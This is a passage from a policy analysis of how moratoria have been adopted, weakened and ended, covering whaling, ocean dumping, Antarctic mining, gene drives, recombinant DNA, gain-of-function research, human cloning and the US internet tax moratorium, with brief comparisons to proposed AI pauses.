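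Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary for arms control, told senators in March that the government had made "no decision specifically on how or what any testing program would look like". He said the alleged foreign tests put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage", but he did not say when it would test (Newsmax, *State Dept*, 2026).

On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American warheads, set off chemical explosives under the Nevada desert. The agency said the aim was to improve the detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA 2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, linked the experiment to the allegations against China. In a decoupled test, a country explodes the weapon in a large underground space that muffles the shock, so monitors may miss it.

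By early December 2026, the United States had not conducted a nuclear test explosion for more than 34 years, since Divider, its last. The test ban treaty had 179 parties but was not in force because it still needed ratification by nine of 44 named countries, including the United States and China. Russia ratified it in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reported fewer than 12 tests worldwide in the past three decades, compared with more than 2,000 since 1945. The lower figure appears to count simultaneous explosions as one test.

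In November Trump met Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen. Their joint declaration promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date, and they announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

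## Moratoria adopted by international bodies

Congress could stop American nuclear tests in 1992 because it controlled the money for them. An international body has no comparable power over its members. It cannot arrest a ship's captain or fine a company, so each government has to enforce a halt under its own laws. A halt does not bind a government that never joined the body, and members can usually leave.

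Agreement is also harder to reach. The International Whaling Commission, which sets the rules for hunting whales, needs three-quarters of the votes to change its binding regulations but only a simple majority to pass a non-binding resolution, according to IISD's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024). The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity decide by consensus, so in practice any determined government can block a decision. The UN General Assembly can adopt resolutions by majority, but these are recommendations, including those on AI and fishing.

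Some treaties also let a member reject a decision without leaving. Under the whaling convention, a new rule does not bind a government that objects within 90 days. If thirty members voted to halt whaling and ten voted against, the ten could object and keep whaling. Those ten would probably include most of the countries with whaling fleets. But without this right, those countries might never have joined a body that could outvote them.

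### From a ten-year halt to zero catch limits

In June 1972 the United Nations conference on the environment in Stockholm urged governments to agree on "a 10-year moratorium on commercial whaling" (United Nations, 1972). The decision belonged to the Whaling Commission, which fifteen whaling nations had founded in 1946. According to Herzog and Parson, the commission had set catch limits higher than its own scientists advised throughout the 1960s.

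The Commission rejected the halt within weeks. The British government, which had voted for the halt at both meetings, told the House of Lords that the Commission had instead extended its existing halts on five endangered species (UK Parliament, *Whales conservation and protection*). The Commission then had only 14 members, and its secretary, Gambell (1992), explained in *Whither Whaling?* that they thought it more practical to regulate each species and stock separately. In 1974 they adopted a new method of setting catch limits as a compromise.

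Australia returned to the idea of a worldwide ban in 1979. Its proposal, as amended by Denmark, would only have directed a committee to report a year later on the procedures such a ban would need, according to an account of the meeting from Fisheries and Oceans Canada. In 1980 a ban on hunting sperm whales failed with 14 votes in favour, 6 against and four abstentions, NZPA-Reuter's *I.W.C. rejects bid to ban sperm-whale hunt* reported. Abstentions do not count, so the ban had 70 per cent of the vote and would have passed if one opponent had changed sides.

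New members helped opponents of whaling reach the required three-quarters majority. The House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Review of the 34th International Whaling Commission Meeting* (1982) says the Commission had about 20 members through the 1970s, of which eight to ten followed Japan. Between 1980 and 1982 another 18 countries joined, most of them opposed to whaling. With 20 votes cast, six against are enough to block a proposal. At the 1982 meeting in Brighton, 32 governments voted yes or no on the halt, so blocking it required nine votes, but only seven governments voted against it.

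The meeting began with five proposals. The United States wanted an indefinite moratorium, while the Seychelles proposed to end commercial whaling after a three-year delay. The leading anti-whaling governments agreed beforehand to support the Seychelles proposal but to try for a two-year delay first. The Netherlands offered an amendment limiting the halt to ten years, then withdrew it. The two-year version passed in committee by 19 to 6, with nine abstentions.

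Several governments still feared that the whaling countries would leave the Commission, so the sponsors made concessions before the final vote. They restored the three-year delay and promised a review by 1990. They also agreed to abstain while the whaling countries raised the catch limits for the intervening years. The committee had recommended a limit of 2,467 minke whales for the Southern Hemisphere, but the full meeting allowed 7,072. The total catch limit for 1983 was only about 2,000 whales below the existing limit of some 14,000. The whaling countries did not promise to accept the halt in return.

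They refused a more consequential exemption, which Latin American governments wanted in order to protect their rights over resources within 200 nautical miles of their coasts. Mexico, Uruguay and Peru tried to draft it during a fifteen-minute break but could not agree on the wording. The congressional staff thought that any such wording would have either defeated the proposal or exempted coastal whaling from it. Since 2019, all of Japan's commercial whaling has taken place within its own 200-mile zone.

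The halt passed by 25 votes to 7, with five abstentions, and would have failed if two of the abstaining governments had voted no. The operative text in *Amendments to the Schedule* states that commercial catch limits for the 1985/86 season "and thereafter shall be zero".

The delegate from St Lucia pointed out that the halt to whaling was technically not a moratorium. The difference favoured opponents of whaling, because resuming it would require a three-quarters majority to raise the limit for each stock. Under the Dutch amendment, the halt would have expired in the mid-1990s, and supporters of the halt would have needed that majority to renew it. A stock with no agreed limit has no protection. That same week the Commission failed to agree on a limit for minke whales in the north-east Atlantic, which left the stock unregulated for 1983, though Norway promised to follow the scientists' advice.

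### Objections, permits and reservations

Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected in time. The rules, as printed in the Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad (1995), state that the zero limits "are not binding upon" objecting governments. Peru withdrew its objection. The Soviet Union kept its objection but ended its commercial whaling in 1987.

The United States supplied some of the enforcement that the Commission lacked. Under two American laws, a country that undermined the whaling convention would lose at least half of its fishing allocation in US waters, and the President could also embargo its fish. Japan withdrew its objection in 1985 under American pressure, according to the Animal Welfare Institute, a campaign group. From 1987 it instead hunted under scientific permits, which the convention lets each government issue to its own ships. Australia sued, and in 2014 the International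 Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify as scientific research under the convention. Japan began a new programme the following year, then left the Commission and resumed commercial whaling in 2019.

Norway kept its objection and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. It sets its own quota, which has grown from 671 minke whales in 2002 to more than 1,000, though its whalers have recently caught less than half of that, according to *Commercial Whaling Opposition* by IFAW, also a campaign group.

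Iceland voted against the halt but did not object, so the zero limits applied to it. It left the Commission in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation declaring that it did not accept the limits. Herzog and Parson note that the legality of this move is disputed. Iceland resumed commercial whaling in 2006.

These three countries killed more than 44,000 whales between 1986 and August 2024, according to *End Commercial Whaling* (2024) by the Environmental Investigation Agency, another campaign group. That is a little over 1,100 a year, about a twelfth of the number the Commission allowed worldwide in 1982. The halt was only partly responsible for the drop, because demand for whale products was already falling and Spain and Chile had decided to close their whaling industries. Even so, the United States would have found it much harder to justify putting pressure on Japan if there had been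 no rule for Japan to break.

### A review that did not end the halt

The 1982 whaling moratorium included a commitment to a review by 1990 "based upon the best scientific advice". Whaling governments had argued throughout that the halt was adopted without regard to scientific advice, so the review was their best chance of ending it.

The Scientific Committee concluded in 1990 that some stocks could withstand limited hunting. Gambell wrote in 1992 that the Antarctic's three-quarters of a million minke whales should be able to sustain modest catches. He also acknowledged that the work had taken longer than planned and the 1990 deadline "has come and gone". The halt stayed in force because the text set a deadline for the review but did not tie the catch limits to it.

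Members then added conditions. In 1992 they voted to require a monitoring scheme before they would set any catch limits. The five sponsors, including Australia and the United States, presented the proposal as a compromise. It passed 16 to 1 with 11 abstentions, and the vote against came from Norway, which wanted to resume whaling immediately, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). Members later accepted the scientists' new formula for calculating safe catches. But the International Whaling Commission (1999) reported that it would not consider limits above zero until it had also settled other issues, including a system of inspectors and observers. Members never agreed on such a system.

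Whaling governments had reason to think that the conditions for lifting the moratorium kept changing. The chairman of the Scientific Committee resigned after members declined to act on the science. But the demand for inspectors was also reasonable, because Soviet fleets had falsified their catch reports for decades, and the 1982 American staff report had found serious errors in the data for Spanish and Peruvian stocks.

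Resolving the scientific dispute could not settle the matter, because many governments now opposed whaling even where it was sustainable. Gambell noted the growing view that whales were worth at least as much alive as dead, as well as concern about cruelty, and neither objection depends on the number of whales.

### Whaling in 2026

The voting rule has protected the moratorium even when its opponents had more votes. In 2006 the Commission voted 33 to 32 for a declaration calling the moratorium "no longer necessary", according to Scoop's *Japan seize majority at whaling commission*, a release from an anti-whaling coalition. Opponents would have needed 49 of those 65 votes to raise a catch limit, 16 more than they had. Animal Welfare Institute's *IWC67 in Florianopolis, Brazil* (2018) describes Japan's later proposal to let a simple majority change quotas. The Commission rejected the proposal,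 and Japan left the Commission the next year.

Supporters of the moratorium on commercial whaling passed a resolution in 2024 by 37 to 12 without Japan's vote, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling*. Norway voted against it and Iceland abstained. At its meeting in Hobart, Tasmania, in autumn 2026, the Commission considered a draft from Antigua and Barbuda on the "sustainable use" of whales, which would have opened a path back to commercial hunting. The draft had four co-sponsors, including Togo and Palau. Kessler (2026), in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*, reported that Grenada, which was not a co-sponsor, withdrew it on the last day.

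The same rule blocks new protection. A proposed whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic, which Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay have sought since the late 1990s, fell four votes short of the required three-quarters majority in Hobart. Greenpeace complained that two supporters, Finland and Luxembourg, had not attended, according to taz's *„Bittere Bilanz“ für Meeressäuger*.

Iceland may soon ban whaling permanently. Its government, which has a majority in parliament, plans to submit a bill in February 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Iceland to propose whaling ban next February, leaving Norway and Japan isolated* (2026). The country's last whaling company has two ships and about 150 seasonal workers. It points out that earlier bills failed, according to Dnews' *Η Ισλανδία βάζει τέλος στη φαλαινοθηρία*. In a June poll, 41 per cent of Icelanders opposed whaling and about a third supported it.

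### Radioactive waste

The London Convention of 1972 prohibited governments from dumping highly radioactive waste, such as spent reactor fuel, at sea. They could still dump low-level waste, which is less dangerous but bulkier and therefore expensive to process on land. Greenpeace began campaigning against all radioactive dumping in 1978 and won support from governments that did not dump radioactive waste themselves, including Spain, the Nordic countries and several Pacific island states.

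In 1983 the parties adopted a voluntary two-year halt while experts assessed the risks. When the experts reached no conclusion, the parties extended the halt indefinitely and asked a new panel to examine, by 1993, the "scientific, political, legal, economic, and social dimensions" of dumping. This made the halt harder to end, because evidence that the waste was harmless would answer only part of the question.

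Because the halt was voluntary, a government could ignore it without filing an objection. Britain intended to keep dumping, until its seafarers' union refused to handle the waste. The Soviet Union routinely dumped waste while denying it. In October 1993 Russia openly dumped hundreds of tons of waste into the Sea of Japan. Its environment minister replied to Greenpeace that the convention did not prohibit this and that Russia had never joined the voluntary halt.

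Three weeks or so later, the parties banned all radioactive dumping. Japan, which had once wanted to dump in the Pacific, and the United States, which had opposed a binding rule, now supported the ban. No government voted against it, though Russia, China, Britain, France and Belgium abstained. The new panel had found no evidence of significant harm from past dumping, so the science had not become more alarming. Herzog and Parson attribute the change to sustained political pressure.

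Russia objected to the ban and said it would continue dumping. It changed its plans after Japan promised to help pay for a processing plant in eastern Russia, and withdrew its objection in 2005. The parties must review the ban every 25 years, but the ban does not lapse if they fail to agree.

### Antarctic minerals

When the Antarctic Treaty governments agreed in 1976 to negotiate rules for mining, they adopted a voluntary halt to exploration and extraction during the talks. This was a bargaining moratorium in Herzog and Parson's terms, and nobody expected it to be permanent. The governments gave up little by adopting it, since companies did not want to invest before they knew the rules.

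Negotiators finished a convention in 1988 that would have allowed Antarctic mining outside protected areas if each project had an environmental assessment and a consensus that it would do no significant harm. Governments adopted the convention unanimously, and it was set to replace the halt on mining with case-by-case permits. It failed because Australia and France refused to ratify it. In the United States, Congress barred American companies from Antarctic mining and endorsed a permanent ban in 1990, while the executive branch pressed other governments to keep the option of mining open.

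The 1991 Madrid Protocol on Antarctica states, "Any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research, shall be prohibited." The prohibition has no expiry date, although Herzog and Parson call it a fifty-year moratorium. Once fifty years have passed since the Protocol entered into force in 1998, any of the governments with decision-making rights can demand a review conference.

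The exit clause that the United States obtained depends on that conference, so no party could use it to leave before about 2053. Until 2048, the governments with decision-making rights can lift the prohibition only by unanimous agreement. No country has mined in Antarctica.

### Bottom trawling and gene drives

In 2004 more than 1,100 scientists called for a moratorium on bottom trawling on the high seas, the waters beyond any country's control. Trawlers drag heavy nets across the seabed and can destroy cold-water corals that took centuries to grow. The General Assembly responded that year by asking governments to consider interim prohibitions case by case.

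Campaigners and several governments, including Palau's, pressed for a general halt in 2006. Iceland and other fishing countries opposed it, and the negotiators wanted a text that everyone could accept. The Assembly's resolution of December 2006 asked regional fisheries bodies to assess bottom fishing by the end of 2008. Fishing that would seriously damage vulnerable ecosystems had to be "managed to prevent such impacts, or not authorized to proceed".

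The resolution let trawlers keep working while officials assessed them, whereas a general halt would have stopped every trawler until governments had written rules. Because the resolution was a recommendation, a government could also depart from it without formally withdrawing. In 2009 the Assembly found that governments had not done enough and called on them not to authorise bottom fishing until they had made the assessments, which was closer to the original demand. Regional bodies closed many underwater mountains and coral areas, but trawling continued elsewhere on the high seas into the 2020s.

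The dispute over gene drives ended in a similar compromise. An engineered gene drive is a genetic change that an organism passes on to nearly all of its offspring instead of about half, so it can spread through a wild population. Scientists hope to use one against the mosquitoes that carry malaria. In 2016 more than 160 organisations called for a moratorium on the technology. A 2018 draft decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity included a call to "refrain from" releases, but the call was in brackets, which mark words that negotiators have not agreed on.

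African governments especially wanted the malaria research to continue. The final decision dropped the call to refrain from releases and asked governments to consider them only when "scientifically sound case-by-case risk assessments have been carried out". It also asked for measures to limit the risks and, where appropriate, the consent of indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected. The decision covers experimental releases, so it is stricter than an ordinary invitation to assess risk. But governments can permit a release without meeting again, and the United States, where much of the research takes place, has never joined the convention. By the end of 2025 nobody had released an engineered gene drive into the wild, probably as much because the research was unfinished as because of the decision.

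### Why some halts hardened

| Case | Activity affected | Ways out of the halt | If governments cannot agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whaling | About 14,000 whales a year in 1982 | Objection, research permit, reservation, withdrawal | Limits stay at zero |
| Radioactive dumping | A few countries' low-level waste | Ignoring the voluntary halt; objecting to the ban | Ban stays |
| Antarctic minerals | No mining yet | After a review conference, from 2048 | Prohibition stays |
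| Bottom trawling | At most a few hundred vessels on the high seas | None needed | Trawling continues under conditions |
| Gene drives | Laboratory research | None needed | Governments decide on each release |

Whether people had another way of getting what they wanted seems to explain the results better than the size of the affected industry does. High-seas trawling was a small part of world fishing and gene drives had no industry, yet neither halt passed, while the whaling halt passed against the votes of seven countries. Countries that dumped waste could process it on land at a higher price, and most whaling countries could do without whale products. Supporters of gene drives thought a halt might mean giving up a way to prevent hundreds of thousands of malaria deaths each year.

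Whether the activity was already halted made a larger difference. Australia and France could protect Antarctica by refusing to ratify a treaty, because a voluntary halt was in place and no company would invest without rules. Trawling was already legal, so Iceland and its allies could protect it by refusing a halt. After the 1982 vote halted whaling, the three-quarters rule that had kept hunting legal for a decade kept it illegal. The halts on whaling and dumping also stayed in force after their reviews, because neither text provided for the halt to end if members disagreed about the results.

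Opposition based on principle also lasted longer. Campaigners against trawling and gene drives argued mainly that the damage could be irreversible, and governments could answer by promising to assess each case. Greenpeace had said from the start that dumping raised moral and political questions, which an assessment could not settle. Antarctic campaigners wanted a park free of mining, however careful the miners were. But principled opposition cannot have been enough, since many critics of gene drives also objected in principle to engineering wild species.

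The right to object weakened the whaling moratorium but did not end it. It may have helped the moratorium pass, because governments that feared a mass walkout could vote yes knowing that whaling countries could object instead of leaving. Of the four countries that objected, only Norway used the right for long.

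## Pauses on biological research

Governments voted to halt whaling and ocean dumping, but a worldwide pause on some genetic experiments began in July 1974 when about a dozen American scientists published a letter. They had no authority over other laboratories and did not know how dangerous the work was, and any team that continued could have overtaken those that stopped. People who want to halt the training of AI models face much the same problems.

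### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

Biologists published the first successful recombinant DNA experiments in 1972. At a conference the next June, researchers worried that altered organisms might escape from a laboratory and cause disease. The organisers asked the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee. Paul Berg, a biochemist who worked in the field, led it.

In its July 1974 letter, the committee asked scientists worldwide to defer the two types of experiment it judged most hazardous. Other recombinant DNA work could continue. The deferral was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found ways to prevent the molecules from spreading. The committee also called for an international meeting and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, to write safety guidelines. Some researchers thought the danger was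 exaggerated, but Herzog and Parson found that all of them complied.

The meeting took place at Asilomar, California, from 24 to 27 February 1975, with more than a hundred scientists, lawyers and journalists, according to Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies*. Participants sorted experiments by estimated risk and matched each category with safety measures. They then ended the pause for all but two categories of experiments, which they thought nobody could yet do safely. A minority objected strongly. Berg later recalled that some scientists and officials were certain that lifting the moratorium "was a blunder".

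NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976, after its director insisted on public hearings. It chose not to make them binding regulations because it wanted to act before support for the Asilomar rules weakened and to keep the guidelines easy to change. It could impose them only on research it funded, but other federal agencies also adopted them, as did most private biotechnology firms, which hoped to avoid the stricter bills then before Congress.

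Within months, NIH began revising the guidelines as evidence grew that scientists had overestimated the risks. Herzog and Parson reported in 2016 that millions of experiments had led to no hazardous incident.

The pause ended on schedule largely because its sponsors had asked for little. It covered two types of experiment and had to last only until a meeting about seven months away. The sponsors also organised that meeting, at Asilomar, which lifted the pause and produced safety rules to replace it. Scientists could resume work without the three-quarters majority that governments needed to resume whaling.

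The participants also had good reason to agree, since many feared that Congress would legislate if they failed. One described the agreed guidelines as "probably the fastest route towards the science we know". Harvard International Review treats this as an ulterior motive. It was certainly self-interested, but it also gave every laboratory a reason to comply, because one reckless experiment could have led to legislation that bound them all.

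Asilomar's organisers also avoided questions that laboratory evidence could not settle. The safety rules did not address deliberate misuse, such as making a dangerous organism on purpose, and the conference did not try to decide whether people should alter genes at all. Disagreement on either point could have prolonged the pause for years.

In July 1976, weeks after NIH issued its guidelines on recombinant DNA research, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and MIT to suspend the riskier experiments for three months. It later extended the request. A board of local residents reviewed the evidence, and in February 1977 the council let the work proceed under a city ordinance that added requirements to the federal rules.

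The NIH guidelines have lasted far longer than the pause. In August 2026, after nearly fifty years, NIH proposed replacing them (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026). The existing rules apply to institutions that receive NIH money and work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. Under the proposal, NIH would still enforce the rules through funding but would extend them to laboratory work with other biohazards, including natural agents that cause human disease.

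### Gain-of-function research and the voluntary pause of 2012

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties, and the disputed kind may make a virus more dangerous. In 2011 teams in Wisconsin and the Netherlands announced that they had altered a bird flu virus so that it could pass between mammals. Critics feared that the virus might be released by accident or used as a weapon, while the researchers argued that the work would help prepare for a pandemic. American and Dutch regulators at first tried to limit publication, but both studies appeared in 2012.

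In January 2012 thirty-nine leading flu researchers announced a sixty-day pause on such experiments. Berg's committee had asked for time to evaluate hazards, whereas the flu researchers wanted time "to explain the public health benefits of this work", describe their safety measures and let governments review their policies. In March they extended the pause indefinitely.

They ended it in early 2013, announcing that work would resume in countries that had approved guidelines. According to Herzog and Parson, most governments, including the US government, had not adopted specific safety rules for the research, and the risk assessment NIH had called for was unfinished. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson wrote in Nature that many of his colleagues had used the pause for "an academic exercise of self-justification".

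As in 1975, the researchers who had paused their work decided when to resume it. Governments and companies adopted the rules that Asilomar's participants had produced, but the flu researchers resumed without settling the dispute over safety, and officials soon intervened.

### The funding pause of 2014

In 2014, several American federal laboratories reported serious safety lapses. That October, the Obama administration paused federal funding for gain-of-function studies on influenza and the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. It also asked privately funded researchers to stop voluntarily. Funding would resume once the government adopted a new policy, which officials expected to take about a year.

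The pause affected only about two dozen experiments. Some researchers complained that it covered routine work on seasonal flu vaccines and slowed the response to a continuing MERS epidemic, and NIH exempted some projects. The government took more than three years to finish its policy. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, according to the news report *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017).

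A panel in the Department of Health and Human Services would now weigh the risks and benefits of the most dangerous proposals before NIH funded them. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reported that critics thought neither the pause nor the later rules had really restricted the riskiest experiments. The panel saw only the projects that funding officials referred to it, so a narrow reading of which proposals met the definition could let a project through without review. It reviewed only a handful in the following years.

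In 2024 the Biden administration issued a broader policy on which experiments needed review. Universities had prepared to apply it from 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

### The order of May 2025

Trump's order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), told agencies to end funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern", such as China, and in countries without adequate oversight. In the United States, agencies were to suspend federally funded research of this kind at least until officials had completed a new policy, which was due within 120 days. Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025) quoted a White House statement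 with a slightly stricter condition, that the policy had to be "developed and implemented".

NIH immediately stopped taking new applications for such research and withdrew its instructions for applying the 2024 policy, according to its *Implementation Update* (2025) of 7 May. The order allowed agencies to make exceptions if they reported them to the White House, but NIH announced in a second *Implementation Update* (2025), on 18 June, that it would accept no requests for exceptions. It gave institutions until the end of the month to find any affected projects it had missed.

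By late July, NIH had suspended dozens of grants. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) protested on behalf of forty organisations that some of the suspended research had long been recognised as essential to public health.

The government issued the new policy on 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the 2 September 2025 deadline. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) turned part of the suspension into a prohibition with no end date. Agencies may not fund "dangerous" gain-of-function research, which the government defines by seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more harmful, and by the risk of serious consequences for society. They may fund "potential" gain-of-function research after a single independent board has reviewed it.

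The board's job is to keep projects out of the prohibited category. A researcher must submit a plan for changing the experiments so that no dangerous gain-of-function research takes place. The board should normally give its recommendation within 90 days, or within 30 if an agency requests an expedited review because of a declared emergency or a need critical to national security. Much will depend on how the board distinguishes research that "could potentially" lead to one of the seven outcomes from research with a "substantial risk" of doing so.

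The government also strengthened enforcement. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current grants and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. Each year, the board may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers declare that their work is not covered.

Privately funded research remains mostly exempt. Institutions that take federal money must report their privately funded projects in these categories, but those that take none are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. The government acknowledged that stopping all such research would require legislation. Trump's order had called for a strategy on private research, with any necessary legislative proposal, within 180 days, but in July 2026 a working group was still due to explore the options. Purely computational research is also exempt unless it involves a country, institution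 or person on the government's list of concern.

The American Society for Microbiology objected that the broad definitions would make it harder for the United States to respond to outbreaks, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, an article from CIDRAP, a centre for infectious disease research at the University of Minnesota. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, wanted the government to spend more on safe facilities and training instead.

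Although the government has issued its policy, the suspension continues until agencies have published instructions for applying it and set up the review board, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The board was due by 18 October and the instructions by 17 November. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes for its researchers, still showed the flagged projects as paused until NIH set its own requirements. By then the suspension had lasted more than eighteen months.

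A pause that gives way to case-by-case review can go on for years if nobody appoints the reviewers. In 1974 Congress passed a four-month moratorium on research with living embryos and fetuses while a commission studied the ethics. Officials lifted it in 1975 but required an ethics board to review proposals. The board's charter and funding expired in 1980, and no one renewed them. Researchers could still apply for federal money, but their proposals could not get the required review. Congress replaced this accidental halt with an explicit ban in 1985 and lifted the ban in 1993.

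### Human cloning

The announcement in February 1997 that Scottish scientists had cloned a sheep, Dolly, led to demands for a ban on human cloning. Almost everyone in American politics opposed making a cloned baby, but they disagreed about cloning embryos for medical research, because the research would destroy the embryos.

Within ten days of the news in February 1997 that scientists had cloned Dolly the sheep, President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning and asked private researchers to observe a voluntary moratorium. The biotechnology industry's trade association agreed at once, and urged him to oppose hasty laws that might also ban useful work with cloned cells. Clinton's bioethics commission, which had ninety days to report, concluded that cloning to create a child was unacceptable. It based this mainly on the health risks because its members could not agree on the wider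 ethics. It recommended a legal moratorium of three to five years, drafted narrowly to protect other research. Clinton then sent Congress a bill for a five-year moratorium.

In early 1998 a scientist announced that he would clone a human before Congress could forbid it. The Food and Drug Administration replied that nobody could try this without its approval. Senate Republicans went further with S. 1601, a bill that would have made it a crime to create a human embryo by the technique used to clone Dolly the sheep, even for research. Drug companies and medical groups campaigned against it. Democrats offered a ten-year ban on implanting a cloned embryo in a womb, which would have left research legal. On 11 February the Senate voted 54 to 42 against moving ahead with S. 1601, and no other cloning bill came to a vote that session.

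The House passed a permanent ban on both reproductive and research cloning by 265 to 162 in 2001, after rejecting a substitute that would have banned only reproductive cloning. It passed a similar ban in 2003 by 241 to 155. Neither reached a vote in the Senate, where supporters of research had a rival bill. In 2002 ten members of the President's Council on Bioethics proposed a compromise that would permanently ban reproductive cloning and impose a four-year moratorium on research cloning. Seven members preferred to let research cloning continue under regulation. Congress adopted neither plan. In 2007 the House rejected a ban limited to reproductive cloning by 204 to 213.

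Each side preferred no law to the other side's law. Opponents of research cloning thought a narrow ban would be worse than none, because scientists could still create embryos but would have to destroy them. Supporters of research thought the existing safeguards against cloned babies were good enough, so they had little to gain from accepting a broad ban.

Suppose all 100 senators want to ban cloning to produce babies, but 44 will vote only for a bill that also bans research cloning, 44 only for one that protects it, and 12 for either. Each bill then has 56 votes, and neither passes because it takes 60 to end a filibuster, the prolonged debate that a minority can use to block a bill.

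A moratorium on research cloning did not solve this problem, because it would have stopped the research from the first day. Its opponents also had reason to doubt that it would end. Since the mid-1990s, Congress has annually renewed a health spending rider that forbids federal funding for research that destroys embryos. Herzog and Parson add that a narrow law on cloning can quickly become outdated, because scientists develop techniques its drafters did not foresee.

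The same dispute prevented a treaty. In 2001 France and Germany asked the UN General Assembly to begin work on a convention against reproductive cloning, expecting broad agreement. Costa Rica and the United States then led a group that wanted to ban research cloning as well. Britain, which had already legalised it, opposed this, as did Belgium. In November 2003 the Assembly's legal committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the matter. A year later governments gave up on a treaty and agreed to negotiate a declaration.

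The General Assembly adopted the declaration in March 2005 by 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions. It called on governments to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity". Supporters of a ban on all human cloning had won the vote, but a government that considered research cloning compatible with human dignity could allow it and still claim to comply. Britain announced that it would not change its policy. The declaration also left reproductive cloning without a binding international ban, although nearly all governments agreed that it should be banned.

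### Who led the pauses and who paid

| Pause | Who led it | Who paid for the work | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Scientists in the field | Mostly governments | Safety rules, then NIH guidelines |
| Bird flu research, 2012–13 | Scientists in the field | Mostly governments | National guidelines where they existed |
| Gain-of-function, 2014–17 | US government | US government | Case-by-case review |
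| Gain-of-function, from 2025 | US government | US government | Funding ban and a review board, not yet in operation in late November 2026 |
| Human cloning, from 1997 | President and industry | Governments and companies | No federal ban; limits on funding |

Scientists who paused their own work bore the losses and decided when to resume. They kept the pauses short, and in 2013 they resumed before most governments had written safety rules. In the American funding pauses, researchers bore the losses but officials decided when the pauses ended. Officials lost little when a policy was late, and both pauses lasted far longer than planned. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that the length of a pause depends heavily on whether the people who can end it are losing anything while it lasts.

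Public funding also made it easier to replace a voluntary pause with rules. NIH could turn the Asilomar recommendations into conditions of its grants without waiting for Congress. By contrast, most advanced AI research takes place in private companies, as Harvard International Review notes in comparing Asilomar with the 2023 open letter that called for a pause on AI. Funding rules had already proved limited in embryo research, which continued on state and private money throughout the federal restrictions.

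Companies joined the cloning moratorium in 1997 but gave up little, because they had no revenue from cloning babies and the moratorium did not cover the research they valued.

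## Shortening the time limit: internet taxes, state AI laws and data centres

The time limit is the easiest term of a moratorium to bargain over. If one side wants two years and the other six, they can settle on four without redefining the activity or writing an exemption. But the limit only sets the date of the next decision, so a pause can last longer than first agreed. In 2012, bird flu researchers announced a sixty-day pause that lasted about a year. In 1998, the US Congress enacted a three-year moratorium on internet taxes that is now permanent.

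### Internet taxes: from no end date to three years

In 1997 Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, and Representative Christopher Cox, a California Republican, proposed a moratorium on state and local internet taxes. Internet companies feared that thousands of jurisdictions would each tax online business in their own way. State and local officials worried about losing the sales taxes that paid for their schools and police. The moratorium would give a commission time to study the question and recommend a policy.

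The original bills to pause internet taxes had no end date. Noto (1998), in *Internet Tax Bills in the 105th Congress*, described how later versions shortened the pause. House subcommittees approved a version that could last eight years, and the Senate Commerce Committee approved one that would run until January 2004. The House passed a bill with a three-year limit in June 1998, and a month later the Senate Finance Committee cut the limit to two years.

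The sponsors also gave way on existing taxes. Their early bills would have overridden the taxes that some states already collected on internet access, but the enacted law included a grandfather clause that initially let 13 states keep theirs.

On the Senate floor, Wyden and John McCain, an Arizona Republican, tried to raise the limit to four years. Wyden presented this as a compromise between the two Senate committees. Unusually, senators argued at length about how long a pause needs to be, in a debate printed in the Congressional Record as *Internet Tax Freedom Act* (1998). Bob Kerrey, a Nebraska Democrat, thought the length should match the task. He said a commission on restructuring the federal tax agency had finished in 15 months, and Congress had given another commission 18 months to study Medicare, the health programme for older Americans. Bob Graham, a Florida Democrat, added that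 God had needed only seven days to create heaven and earth.

Wyden replied that a two-year moratorium would leave less than six months to act, because the commission would report in May 2000 and the moratorium would end that October. He listed ten states whose legislatures did not meet every year. Graham replied that the states could not make distant sellers collect their taxes without permission from Congress, which was in session almost all the time. Graham had the stronger argument, since the reform the states most wanted needed a federal law. He also suspected that the extra time was meant to let companies and customers get used to not paying the tax and organise to keep it that way.

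The Senate rejected a four-year moratorium by 52 to 45, and Congress settled on three years. Graham and his allies had won a shorter limit, but Byron Dorgan, a North Dakota Democrat on their side, had warned that supporters would ask for an extension and that somebody would then suggest making the moratorium permanent. Dale Bumpers, an Arkansas Democrat who was about to retire, predicted that a senator would later ask for more time to study the question and that others would "buy it again."

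### How three years became permanent

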